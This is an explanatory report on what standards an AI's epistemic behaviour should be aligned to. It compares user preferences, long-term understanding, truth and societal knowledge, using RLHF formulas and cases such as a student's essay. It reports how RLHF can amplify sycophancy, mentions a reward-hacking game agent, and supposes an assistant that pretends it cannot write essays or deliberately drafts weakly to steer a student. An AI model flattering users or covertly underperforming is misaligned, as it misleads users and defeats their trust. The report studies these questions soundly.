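# What Should an AI's Epistemic Behaviour Be Aligned To? The Difficulty of Specifying What People Want from Knowledge

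## What an epistemic alignment target is

Millions of people now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look things up, check arguments and get advice, often in place of a search engine. Each answer involves choices, such as which claims to state flatly, which to qualify and what to leave out. The companies that train the models shape these choices whether or not they intend to, so they need some account of what a good choice is.

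Epistemic alignment is part of AI alignment, the wider problem of making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides that problem into a technical part (how to build a system that reliably follows given values) and a normative part (which values to build in). Gabriel doubts that we can solve the technical part first and choose the values later, because the training method may limit which values a system can take on. For instance, a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward is more compatible with moral theories that maximise some quantity than with theories built on rights. This report is about the normative part as it applies to knowledge.

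### Behaviour, goals, targets and proxies

An AI system's epistemic behaviour is what it asserts, omits, hedges, cites, challenges or declines to answer. Suppose someone asks three systems that learned from the same medical literature whether a herbal remedy works. One might say no, another might report that trials found no effect and link to them, and the third might decline to answer and recommend a doctor.

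An epistemic goal is an aim concerning truth, knowledge, understanding or the avoidance of error. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, uses the term in much the same way. These goals can conflict even within one person. For example, someone who cares most about avoiding error will accept few claims and so miss many true ones.

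An alignment target is the standard that a developer means the system to satisfy. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define the term more narrowly, as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, a formula that scores behaviour so that training can raise the score. This report uses the broader sense, but their definition usefully implies that a target must be clear enough to judge an actual answer by. They point to an exercise in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. One of the resulting "values" was "The AI should always do the right thing", which doesn't tell a developer what the model should do. "Be truthful" is better, but it still doesn't tell an assistant what to do when someone gives it a page of lecture notes.

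A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target, such as a thumbs-up rating. Developers need proxies because nobody can tell from a conversation how much the user has come to understand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes target from proxy for preferences in general. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things but are not themselves the target. Clicks are even weaker evidence, because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, a person may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects what they value.

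The gap between proxy and target matters more the harder training optimises the proxy. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles collecting points, never finishing the race. He warns that maximising even a proxy that is almost right can produce results that are disastrous by the standard people hold.

### How ratings become behaviour

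For chatbots the usual proxy is a human choice between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a preference model, also known as a reward model, to these comparisons. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). In the common Bradley-Terry form, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

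P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

A lead of one point therefore predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73 per cent of the time. Further training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. In the idealised case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r(x, y)), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Training makes whatever raters tended to like more frequent, regardless of why they liked it.

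Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, for example by confirming a mistaken sum or accepting a false premise. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can increase it. If answers that endorse a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it, even weak optimisation makes endorsement more common. To measure how often this happens, they took factual questions, added pressure from a user who held a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

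When Shapira and colleagues next had a model produce several answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the prompts where correction scored higher. The same selection pressure can therefore make a system more or less truthful, depending on which answers score higher. The 30 to 40 per cent figure comes from preference models scoring responses written for the test, so it is not the rate at which a deployed chatbot flatters people. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, as with a thumbs-up button, because a rater who shares the misconception will tend to favour the answer that repeats it.

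### Two levels and two cases

Choosing a better proxy requires defining the target it stands for, a task Marchal and colleagues call "nontrivial". They distinguish two levels of the task. At the individual level, one judges an AI system by how it affects its user's knowledge and thinking, and at the societal level, by how it affects the knowledge that a community holds, produces and can correct. Neither level supplies a single goal. A person may want a quick answer now and a deep understanding of the subject eventually, but a habit of quick answers can get in the way of that understanding. Within a society, some people want almost no limits on speech, while others want limits on speech they regard as harmful.

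At the individual level, Marchal and colleagues give the example of a user with some notes. An assistant might offer, unasked, to turn the notes into a finished essay, and so encourage the user to hand over the work. They would prefer it to ask something like "What are your thoughts on this structure?", if the user so wishes. They do not say who the user is, but suppose it is a student who, to make the case harder, asks outright for the essay. The student wants a finished text tonight but also wants to be able to build an argument, a skill that writing the essay would train. Both wishes are the student's own, so an appeal to "what the user wants" does not decide between them. The proviso about the user's wishes does not help much either, because if the assistant follows the wish for tonight, the student gets the essay, and the long-term goal counts only for people who had already put it first.

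In the other case, one user's wishes conflict with the interests of everyone else. Someone wants to explore the Flat Earth theory in depth. An assistant that strictly followed this preference might give a comprehensive, non-judgemental account of the theory's internal logic, its main proponents and the "evidence" they offer. The curiosity may be harmless, and a teacher preparing a lesson on bad arguments could make the same request. But an assistant that answers everyone this way may make a debunked theory seem respectable and help it spread.

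Marchal and colleagues propose to handle such conflicts in layers. Every system would respect a fixed minimum, for example by refusing to produce content that incites violence or poses a clear and immediate risk to public health. Above that minimum, the system would by default add the societal considerations as context and leave control with the user. The flat Earth request seems to fall well above the minimum, so the user would get the deep dive, with some astronomy as context. The proposal doesn't specify how much astronomy to include or what the assistant should do when the user asks it to stop.

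Eliminating sycophancy would not settle either case. The student has stated no false belief for the assistant to endorse, and the essay could be entirely accurate. The Flat Earth user has asked to explore a theory without professing to believe it, and the assistant can describe what its proponents claim without saying anything false. Both systems could pass a strict test of accuracy while their developers still disagreed about whether they had behaved well.

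### Three uses of "epistemic alignment"

Researchers use the phrase for different kinds of fit, and the differences are easy to miss because the examples overlap.

Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, use the term to mean the fit between a user's epistemic preferences (how they want information selected, sourced, qualified and presented) and what the system delivers. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, writes about science and means the fit between a machine-learning system's objective and what a particular research context ultimately seeks, whether truth, knowledge or understanding. His cases include AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures very accurately although its training objective did nothing to enforce an understanding of how proteins fold. Marchal and colleagues mean fit with human epistemic goals generally, both individual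 and societal.

This last and widest use is the subject here. It includes the question of whose goals count and for how much, which the narrower uses can set aside. A system could match the Flat Earth user's preferences perfectly and still be misaligned in the wide sense. Clark and colleagues would not deny this, since they say that tailoring answers to preferences at the expense of everything else may lead to sycophancy.

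A more technical literature also comes close to the topic without using the phrase in any of these ways. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) groups 17 papers that treat alignment as reliability in dialogue, meaning that responses should stay factually grounded and consistent from one turn to the next. Those papers implicitly assume that users want these properties. Most users probably do, but the properties don't determine whether an assistant writes the student's essay or declines to.

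### Three problems in specifying the target

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) distinguishes a normative, an epistemic and a dynamic problem that make any alignment target hard to specify. He is writing about human values in general, but the student's essay shows all three problems.

The normative problem is to decide what the target should be. Should the assistant serve the request for a finished text, the student's wish to learn to write, or perhaps the teacher and future employers who will read the grade as a sign of ability? More data about students would not answer this. As Gabriel argues about values in general, we cannot work out what ought to be done simply by studying what people do or believe, because they may be mistaken. Even if nine students in ten accept the offer of a ready-made essay, that does not show whether the offer serves them well.

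The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will cause. ("Epistemic" here refers to the developer's own lack of knowledge, and the problem would arise just as much for an AI system that drove a car.) The assistant has only a request and a page of notes, so it cannot tell whether the student has mastered the material and is short of time, or has copied the notes from a friend and will be examined on them next week. Even if it knew everything the student wanted, it could not be sure of the consequences. A question about structure might make the student think, or it might send the student to a rival product that writes the essay without asking. The evidence would also be slow to arrive, since Marchal and colleagues expect that the loss of skills through reliance on AI may take years to show.

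The dynamic problem is that the target changes, and the AI system may be part of the reason. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where a system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. For example, a student who receives finished essays for a year may come to see drafting as a job for software and report complete satisfaction, while a student whose assistant kept asking questions may come to prize the independence they gained. Because each design would help produce users who approve of it, the developer could not use a survey at the end of the year to determine which design had been right at the start.

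To judge whether an assistant is misaligned, we must state the standard it should follow before we see how things turn out. Großmann gives a good reason for this. If any bad result can count afterwards as proof of misalignment, the charge becomes almost impossible to refute. If the student fails the examination in June, for example, that alone doesn't show that the assistant misbehaved in March, because it might have followed a sensible standard and had bad luck.

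He concludes from these problems that alignment is fundamentally underspecified. This is plausible for alignment with "human values" as a whole. It is less of a problem for the narrower question of how an assistant should handle knowledge, because he grants that developers can state targets for narrow tasks and can build useful systems even when objectives conflict. The three problems are better read as tests for any proposed target: what justifies it, how a developer could tell whether an answer meets it, and whether it still gives guidance once the system has begun to change its users.

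### The five candidates

The proposals in this debate come down to five targets, which people often combine. An assistant could follow the user's preferences, giving people the information they ask for in the form they ask for it. It could serve the user's long-term good, which defenders of this target take to mean the user's understanding and ability to reason independently. It could aim at truth, leaving people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. It could serve society's knowledge, protecting what a community jointly knows and can correct even where a particular user would be content with less. Or it could follow standards set by an agreed procedure, whether through the "procedural consensus" that Marchal and colleagues offer as a minimum or through explicit, revisable norms for weighing evidence like those *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes.

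## The case for following the user's own preferences

Following the user's preferences is the simplest of the five targets. Its defenders need only believe that, for most questions, nobody is better placed than the user to decide what the answer is for and how good it needs to be.

### Why one default doesn't suit everyone

People ask the same question for different reasons. A parent whose child wants to know why the sky is blue may need two sentences, while a physics teacher planning a lesson needs a proper account of how air scatters light. Neither is wrong about what is worth knowing. Clark and colleagues, who have worked out this target in the most detail, note that people's inquiries in general sometimes call for deep understanding and sometimes only for passing familiarity.

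People also differ over what makes an answer good. Researchers in epistemic cognition, a topic in educational psychology, study how people think about knowledge and how to acquire it. Clark and colleagues borrow the AIR model from two of these researchers, Chinn and Rinehart, who describe a person's outlook in terms of aims, ideals (the standards an answer must meet) and reliable processes. Suppose two people with back pain both want to know whether an exercise works. They share an aim, but their ideals differ if one accepts only effects that appear in controlled trials and the other wants an explanation that fits their own experience. They may also trust different processes, with one searching medical journals and the other asking a physiotherapist. Clark and colleagues cite research finding that such beliefs vary between cultures and academic disciplines.

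Another argument is that users should decide what they learn about. A librarian who hands over a book on astrology may think the reader would do better to study astronomy, but the choice belongs to the reader. On this view, the Flat Earth user asked how the theory's claims fit together, and an assistant that instead answers whether the theory is true has made that choice for the user.

It is doubtful that any default is neutral, which weakens the objection that a neutral default would respect everybody. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a paper on language models and knowledge, argues that developers' standing instructions, refusal policies and habits of tone affect whether a sentence comes across as advice, evidence or a command, and that the way developers combine human feedback determines which perspectives become dominant.

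The training formulas in the previous section show how this can happen, because a preference model gives an answer the same score for every user. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a long one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the short answer then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. If both answers were equally likely before training and β, which multiplies the score in the exponent of the earlier formula, is 10, the short answer becomes (60/40)^10, or about 58, times as likely as the long one. Users will then almost never get the long answer unless they ask for it, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred it.

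### The user profile

Clark and colleagues represent what a user wants as an epistemic profile with three parts:

E_u = ⟨r_u, p_u, t_u⟩

The first part, r_u, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the user's position on the error-ignorance trade-off, the choice between risking false beliefs and missing true ones. A user at 0 wants as few false claims as possible, even if the answer leaves out some true ones. A user at 1 wants everything that may be relevant and accepts that some of it will be wrong.

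The second part, p_u, is a partial order over possible responses, meaning that it ranks some responses above others but may leave some pairs unranked. The third, t_u, is a list of n zeros and ones that records which aids, such as citations or a confidence rating, the user wants for judging how much to trust the answer.

A system has a matching profile, E_s = ⟨r_s, p_s, t_s⟩, which describes how it delivers information. The two are misaligned when

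d(E_u, E_s) > θ

where d is the distance between the profiles and θ is the largest acceptable mismatch. By this definition the same system, behaving in the same way, can be aligned with one user and misaligned with the next.

For example, suppose a physician and a casual reader both ask, "Can someone who takes lisinopril also take ibuprofen?" (Lisinopril is a common drug for high blood pressure.) Consider three possible responses. Response A is a detailed account of mechanisms, patients at risk and monitoring, B is a short answer in plain words with the main warning, and C only tells the user to ask a doctor. With made-up numbers, the profiles might look like this:

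| | Physician | Casual reader |
|---|---|---|
| r_u | 0.8 (include rare and weakly supported effects) | 0.2 (include only well-established effects) |
| p_u | A above B, B above C | B above A, B above C, A and C unranked |
| t_u: citations, evidence grades, confidence in plain words | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The assistant would tell the physician that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure and that the combination can impair kidney function, especially in patients who are older or dehydrated, have kidney disease or also take a diuretic. It would mention the risk of raised potassium, suggest which blood tests to monitor, and include less certain findings, with a source and an evidence grade for each. It would tell the casual reader that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, particularly with regular use, and can harm the kidneys when taken with lisinopril. It would add that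 this is well established and that the reader should check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking the two together.

The casual reader's ranking is a guess, and there is some evidence against it. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) studied conversations between users and an AI agent. The agent answered at a proficient or expert level 77 per cent of the time, and answers at that level correlated with a better experience whatever the user's own level. Answers pitched below the user's level correlated with a worse experience, particularly on complex tasks. However, users wrote more when the agent matched their level. These are correlations, but they suggest that a developer who simplifies answers for supposed beginners may be misjudging what beginners want.

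### Ten things a user may need to control

Clark and colleagues identify ten challenges in communicating such preferences to a language model. Four of them concern epistemic responsibility, meaning the practices that help people acquire accurate knowledge. The first is to reduce the need for prompting expertise, since the quality of an answer depends on how the user words the request and a friendly chat box hides this. The second is to calibrate how often the model declines to answer, because a model that declines too rarely may produce harmful answers and one that declines too often is useless. The third is to decide which range of viewpoints to include. Wikipedia has a clear rule, which is to include major views and significant minority views with prominent advocates, but Clark and colleagues think it may be too restrictive. The fourth concerns hedging language, because a model that treats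 every position even-handedly can misrepresent how much support each has, for example by saying that opinions differ on the shape of the Earth.

The first challenge they list under personalisation is frame-dependence, where the right answer depends on the setting. For example, whether it is acceptable to eat with your left hand has a different answer in India than in much of the world. The second, ambiguity resolution, concerns questions with several valid answers. A security professional and an elderly beginner would need different answers about how to make a secure password. The system must know something about the person to choose between those answers, so user attributes are a third challenge. The fourth is minimising sycophancy, since a system can use the same knowledge to fit its answer to the user's mistakes.

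The other two challenges concern testimonial reliability, or how a user can judge whether to believe what the model asserts. Effective routing means sending a task to a better tool where one exists, such as a calculator for sums or the official documentation for a programming detail. Citation and reference verification is harder than adding links, because the cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be unreliable. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised users' trust even when the citations were random. A system could therefore match t_u exactly, by supplying every citation the user wanted, without making the user any better at judging the answer.

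### What users ask for and what companies offer

To see whether people want this kind of control, Clark and colleagues collected custom instructions, the standing notes in which users tell a chatbot how to behave. They used a language model to pick out 128 examples from two years of posts on Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Claude. Another model marked which of the ten challenges each example addressed. Two human experts checked the labels and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89). Of the instructions, 92.1 per cent addressed at least one challenge and 80.3 per cent addressed several.

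Many users tried to suppress default behaviour, for example by telling the model to skip disclaimers or, in one case, never to mention Fahrenheit or miles. Others told it to act as the most qualified expert on the subject. A few wrote elaborate systems of settings, such as "V=1" for a brief reply and "V=3" for an in-depth one. Clark and colleagues call these folk theories of how models work, because users share them without measuring whether they help.

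Clark and colleagues seem too generous in regarding these results as strong validation of their framework. They gave the labelling model the ten challenges and asked it to look for them, so it would not have reported any others. People who post their instructions on Reddit are also presumably more demanding than most users. The conflicts between users' instructions are better evidence for their position. On hedging, for instance, one user wants no moral advice or qualifiers, while another insists that the model stay neutral, so no single default would please both.

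Clark and colleagues also had two annotators review five documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, including descriptions of their models and release notes for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's documents addressed all ten challenges. Anthropic's covered several but had little on hedging or the range of viewpoints. The products lagged behind the documents. Both companies let users write custom instructions, but neither offered a dedicated control for citation standards, uncertainty or balance of perspectives, and users could not check whether the system had applied their instructions.

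That was in early 2025, and the companies have since added a good deal of personalisation, most of it affecting how the assistant writes. In December 2025, OpenAI let users turn warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists up or down (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes this as adjusting "the vibe". On 7 October 2026, the company began rolling out a version that can choose for itself between text, diagrams and interactive tools (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

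Anthropic has done more about user attributes. According to its *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory of past chats became available to free users in March 2026, and users have been able to edit it since August. The memory excludes topics such as health or beliefs unless the user opts in, which protects privacy but may leave out facts relevant to a question about a drug. None of these features lets users set standards of evidence. ChatGPT users can reduce emoji with a menu option, but to get primary sources they still have to write an instruction, which may not work.

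Compliance with a user's instructions is also hard to check. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) describes a tool in which one model converses with another and flags any answer that seems to break the user's instructions. In a test of GPT-5 Chat with 65 instructions from the Reddit collection, the tool raised at least one flag for 84.6 per cent of the instructions. Two expert reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Both saw a violation in only 22.2 per cent of them, and at least one did in 48.1 per cent. Agreement between the reviewers was modest (kappa = 0.38). If experts who can see both the instruction and the answer often disagree about whether the model complied, a developer will struggle to use "follow the user's preferences" as a standard for judging answers.

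### Problems with the formula

Clark and colleagues don't specify the distance d, and it isn't obvious how anyone could, because the profile combines a number, an ordering and a list of yes/no choices. Suppose two assistants both rank responses as the physician does. The first matches her r_u of 0.8 but supplies none of the aids she wants. The second supplies the right aids but has an r_s of 0.3. If we add the gap in r to the share of aids that are wrong, the first assistant is 0.67 away from her and the second is 0.5 away, so the second is better aligned. If we count the gap in r twice, the second is 1.0 away and the first is better aligned. The definition gives no reason to prefer either weighting. We would also need a rule for comparing orderings when the user ranks a pair that the system doesn't.

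The single number r_u is also too coarse, because the physician may want every rare interaction on the list, including doubtful ones, but tolerate no error about the dose.

Ordering the answers is also difficult. Ranking 1,000 candidate answers completely would mean deciding the order of 499,500 pairs, and a chatbot could produce vastly more answers than that. The physician also can't rank answers by their content in advance, because she is asking in order to learn it. At best she can rank kinds of answer. Clark and colleagues split a request into requirements that any answer must satisfy and context that orders the answers that do. This is much closer to what people can supply, but the system still has to guess most of the ordering.

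The profile also changes with the question and over time. The same physician may want two sentences about a film and a full literature review about a drug. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, account for this by indexing each preference by user, context, attribute and time. They simulated four users, based on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with 14 preferences each at work and in private life. Over 99 sessions covering four simulated months, five of each user's preferences changed.

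Li and colleagues then tested whether assistants with different memory systems could keep track of these preferences. Assistants that searched past conversations did no better than those with no memory, while one that kept notes in files chose better settings but applied preferences outside their proper context. Even with the correct preference available, the assistants often reverted to their defaults. Sitcom characters are weak evidence about real people, and these preferences concerned things like tone and when to ask permission. Still, preferences about evidence are probably harder to infer, because a user's reaction to a long-winded answer reveals more than a reaction to a poorly sourced one.

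### When the user wants agreement

The order p_u ranks whole responses, so it can rank them by conclusion as well as by form. If a user ranks "You're right" highest, a system that always gives that response is close to the user's profile. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe their project as bidirectional alignment, in which AI systems adapt to what people specify and people adapt to what the systems can do.

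Clark and colleagues' answer to the sycophancy objection doesn't explain when an assistant should refuse to follow a preference. The idea comes from *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a review of over 400 papers by Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024). They include learning to understand and criticise AI systems in the human side of alignment, and people with those skills would be harder to flatter. But Shen and colleagues also list reasons against making preferences the goal of alignment, among them that people have preferences for things that harm them, and they choose human values instead. Clark and colleagues therefore answer an objection to following preferences with a framework that doesn't treat preferences as the final target.

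A defender could instead separate form from content, so that the user controls length, tone, depth and sourcing while the evidence determines the conclusion. Whether current models can keep the two apart is partly an empirical question. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users, including age, education and personality, and had another model compare their answers with ones given without a description. When users asked for personal advice, the descriptions made the models more emotionally validating and more hesitant, but also less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In debates, the descriptions made the models more open to the user's position. In a further ten-round test, a single model abandoned its stance significantly more often when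 its opponent's arguments drew on supposed personal experience. The study found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual questions.

The result is mildly encouraging for those who defend following the user's preferences, since knowing about a user didn't always make the models more compliant. But the personal descriptions the models received didn't include any wishes about evidence, and obeying a user's wish to hear agreement could have quite different effects.

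### Defaults and correction

A defender can concede most of the technical objections, because following someone's preferences doesn't require a complete profile. The assistant can start from a sensible default and let the user say "shorter", "add sources" or "stop hedging". People can make these corrections by comparing the answer on the screen with a slightly different one, without ranking every possible response or measuring a distance.

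When the assistant knows too little about the user, it can ask. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 500 dialogues in five languages, three annotators per dialogue chose between response strategies, and their choices changed with how much the assistant knew about the user's preferences. In each situation a small set of strategies received over 80 per cent of the choices, so a developer could build reasonable defaults without a full profile of any user. Interviews for *U-Lens* (2026), a project on showing uncertainty in long answers, also support adjustable defaults. Participants wanted the most doubtful claims first and the details only on request, and one suggested a small clickable marker beside a sentence. Clark and colleagues similarly propose persistent settings for citations, uncertainty and range of views, with labels that show how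 those settings shaped an answer.

This reply works best for faults that users can see. The physician notices that there are no citations and asks for some. If the casual reader's answer leaves out the kidney warning, the reader has no reason to ask for it. User corrections therefore work well for choosing an answer's form but poorly for balancing error against ignorance, since users can't object to a false claim they believe or a true one they never see. Many people also never correct anything and get the default, which the developer must justify by something other than those users' stated preferences.

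The student's essay is a harder case. Suppose the student has written "Make me do my own drafting" in the custom instructions, then types "Just write it" at eleven at night. GPT-5 Chat would probably write the essay, because in the *Offscript* tests it consistently put the latest message ahead of the standing instruction. Clark, Bai and Mitra ask whether models should behave this way and leave the question open. A developer could let students lock the earlier instruction so that it is difficult to undo at night. But the lock and the request to remove it both express the student's own preferences, so the developer would have to decide which has more authority.

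## The case for serving the user's long-term understanding and independence

A student tells an assistant, "Make me do my own drafting," and later, at eleven at night, "Just write it." People who think an assistant should serve the user's long-term good have a reason to prefer the earlier instruction, because it describes an ability the student wants to acquire, while the later one describes what would be convenient before bed. If the assistant always does what is convenient, the student may finish the year with good marks but without the skill they enrolled to learn.

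Marchal and colleagues suggest that future alignment methods could prioritize lasting goods such as epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own reasoning. An assistant built this way would "scaffold rather than substitute" reasoning. Given the student's notes, it might ask which of them the main claim depends on, point out that two of them contradict each other, and leave the student to resolve the contradiction. After a few essays it could stop mentioning contradictions, because the student would be looking for them unprompted. An assistant that substituted its own reasoning would resolve the contradiction itself and hand over a smooth text, and the student might never learn that the notes conflicted.

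Beyond essay writing, Marchal and colleagues fear that an assistant which solves problems before users have put them into words could weaken curiosity, the habit of noticing a gap in one's knowledge and framing a question about it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, contrasts chatbots with search engines, whose users had to compare sources and judge their credibility. A chatbot searches, weighs and summarises in one step. Because an explanation is always available, users may keep the illusion of understanding while losing the ability to check it.

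*Beyond Epistemia* describes independence as the ability to understand the limits of what one has delegated and to step in when the system reaches them. By that test, a student who lets the assistant format the bibliography gives up almost no independence. If they can't tell whether the essay's conclusion follows from its evidence, they have given up a good deal, even if they approved every paragraph.

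### From instructions to values

Gabriel sets out six things that an AI system could align with. Here is how each might apply to the student who asks for an essay:

| The AI aligns with | Meaning | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Turn the notes into an essay, mistakes included |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Write an essay fit to hand in, correcting obvious slips |
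| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Write it, since the student has accepted every essay so far |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Write it or not, depending on what the student would want on learning, say, that the exam is handwritten |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Probably help the student write, since education and autonomy are parts of well-being |
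| Values | What the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Also consider the teacher who will mark the essay and the classmates who wrote their own |

Gabriel moves down this list because he finds faults with the earlier items. Behaviour, for instance, is poor evidence of what someone wants, since many goals would explain the same choices. A student who accepts an essay every week may be lazy, ill, or busy with a subject they care about more. People also adapt their preferences to what they have come to expect, so a student who has always heard that they write badly may have stopped wanting to write well.

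The case for long-term understanding draws on both informed preferences and interests, which are easy to confuse. They differ when a student who knows all the consequences would still rather have the essay. Instead of either, Gabriel prefers principles that combine the user's direction with fixed limits, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. Under that rule, the student could have the essay unless handing it in wronged somebody else.

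### What a better-informed user would want

As Gabriel notes, serving the preferences a user would have if well informed means correcting the preferences we actually observe. This is a less modest correction than it sounds, because someone has to decide what it should be. Telling the student that the exam is handwritten is plainly giving information, but telling them that writing is among the pleasures of an educated life is closer to advertising.

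Information also doesn't, by itself, change people's goals. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full knowledge and sound practical reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one. A student who wants only the qualification could read every study on lost skills and still accept an essay written by the AI. To rule this out, one would have to claim that some goals are irrational in themselves, as some philosophers say of devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. Other philosophers deny that reason applies to goals, and those who accept the idea disagree about which goals reason requires.

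A further difficulty with epistemic goals is that a fully informed version of the student would already know how to build an argument and so would have no use for practice. The developer therefore needs to know what that person would advise the actual student to do, rather than what they would want for themselves. Their advice would depend on how much they cared about the student's marks, free time and discomfort, and more information wouldn't settle how to weigh these.

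Experimenters can stipulate what a user wants in the long term. Kelley and Riedl generated test scenarios from a template that required a long-term objective, introduced with "You genuinely want to", and a present preference that conflicted with it. The AI's own goal had to match the long-term objective. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model serves a long-term goal it has been given, but a deployed assistant gets only a request such as "Just write it" and has to guess the user's long-term goal.

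### Steering someone without asking

A developer who feels sure what is good for users may be tempted to build it in without asking them. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, and Alvin Goldman began the modern debate about it in 1991 with an example from the courts. Judges sometimes keep evidence from a jury, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors may reason better without it. Joshi (2025) explains in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that this breaks a norm that sounds hard to fault. In Goldman's version, anyone who controls the evidence someone else will use should, from a purely epistemic point of view, provide all the relevant evidence they can with almost no effort or expense.

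In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij goes further, arguing that we cannot rely on ourselves to improve our own thinking and should accept a general policy of interference. On his definition, as Bullock sets it out in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims at least partly to make them epistemically better off.

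Much of what a scaffolding assistant does falls outside this definition. If it offers to either write the essay or ask questions while the student writes, it has consulted the student. Even an open refusal may not count as interference, because the student can still write the essay or use another product. But an assistant would meet all three conditions if it pretended it couldn't write essays, or if it deliberately wrote a weak draft to make the student repair it. Bullock also counts giving people information they don't want as interference. That would include an assistant that keeps adding astronomy after the Flat Earth user has told it to stop.

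Both philosophers hold that such interference is justified only if there is good reason to expect that the person will end up epistemically better off. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that all other considerations must either favour the interference or be neutral, because it is often unclear how to weigh knowledge against other goods. Bullock thinks this is too strict and gives the example of Daphne, who took a genetic test to learn whether her children could inherit Tay-Sachs disease. Now pregnant, she has decided that she doesn't want the result and grows more anxious by the week. Her doctor knows that the result rules the disease out. Telling her seems right on balance, even though overriding her decision counts against it.

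Bullock argues that a consideration of this kind will always exist, because competent adults have a claim to decide whether others interfere in matters that mainly concern them. She calls this personal sovereignty, which differs from epistemic autonomy. An assistant can promote one at the expense of the other. For example, an assistant that keeps questioning an unwilling student might improve the student's reasoning while overriding their say in how they spend the evening.

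A paternalist must therefore find a reason strong enough to outweigh sovereignty, and Bullock thinks both candidates fail. If knowledge matters because it makes people's lives go better, the paternalist must also accept making people more ignorant whenever ignorance would do them good, as with a placebo that works only on a deceived patient or an inflated self-image that helps someone avoid depression. If knowledge matters in its own right, that seems too weak a reason to override sovereignty. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to someone asleep, who learns quantum mechanics despite having no interest in it and could fairly complain.

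A defender of the long-term target might answer that the student, unlike the sleeper, wants to learn. Bullock thinks the complaint would stand even if the sleeper had wanted to learn quantum mechanics. This seems right, since people can want an end without agreeing to every means. The student's wish to write well gives the assistant a reason to offer questions, but not permission to sabotage the draft.

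Joshi objects on more practical grounds that evidence about one subject bears on others, so steering someone's belief in one area can distort their reasoning elsewhere. For example, an assistant might leave out a badly flawed study to avoid confusing someone about a diet. Their view of the diet becomes more accurate, but they may now think that journals publish fewer bad studies than they really do. Joshi concludes that a paternalist needs an exceptionally strong epistemic position, which people rarely have. A judge at least controls most of what a jury hears during a trial. An assistant may know far more than the user about nutrition, but it usually knows little about the user's other beliefs.

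### Independence or true beliefs

Even with the user's consent, a person's long-term epistemic good has several parts. Bullock mentions teachers who trade truth for understanding by letting beginners think Newton's mechanics is a complete account of motion, because this makes quantum mechanics easier to learn later. Pritchard, in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, argues that we can't evaluate epistemic paternalism by true belief alone, because certain epistemic standings have a special value. A developer who aims an AI at several goods needs to know how much of one to give up for another.

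Suppose Maria has 200 questions about pensions over a year. If she accepts the assistant's answer every time, 190 of her beliefs will be true. If the assistant guides her through the rules and leaves the conclusions to her, only 150 will be true, but she will become much better at reasoning about pensions. Deferring to the assistant gives her 40 more true beliefs, but guided reasoning is better if the aim is autonomy.

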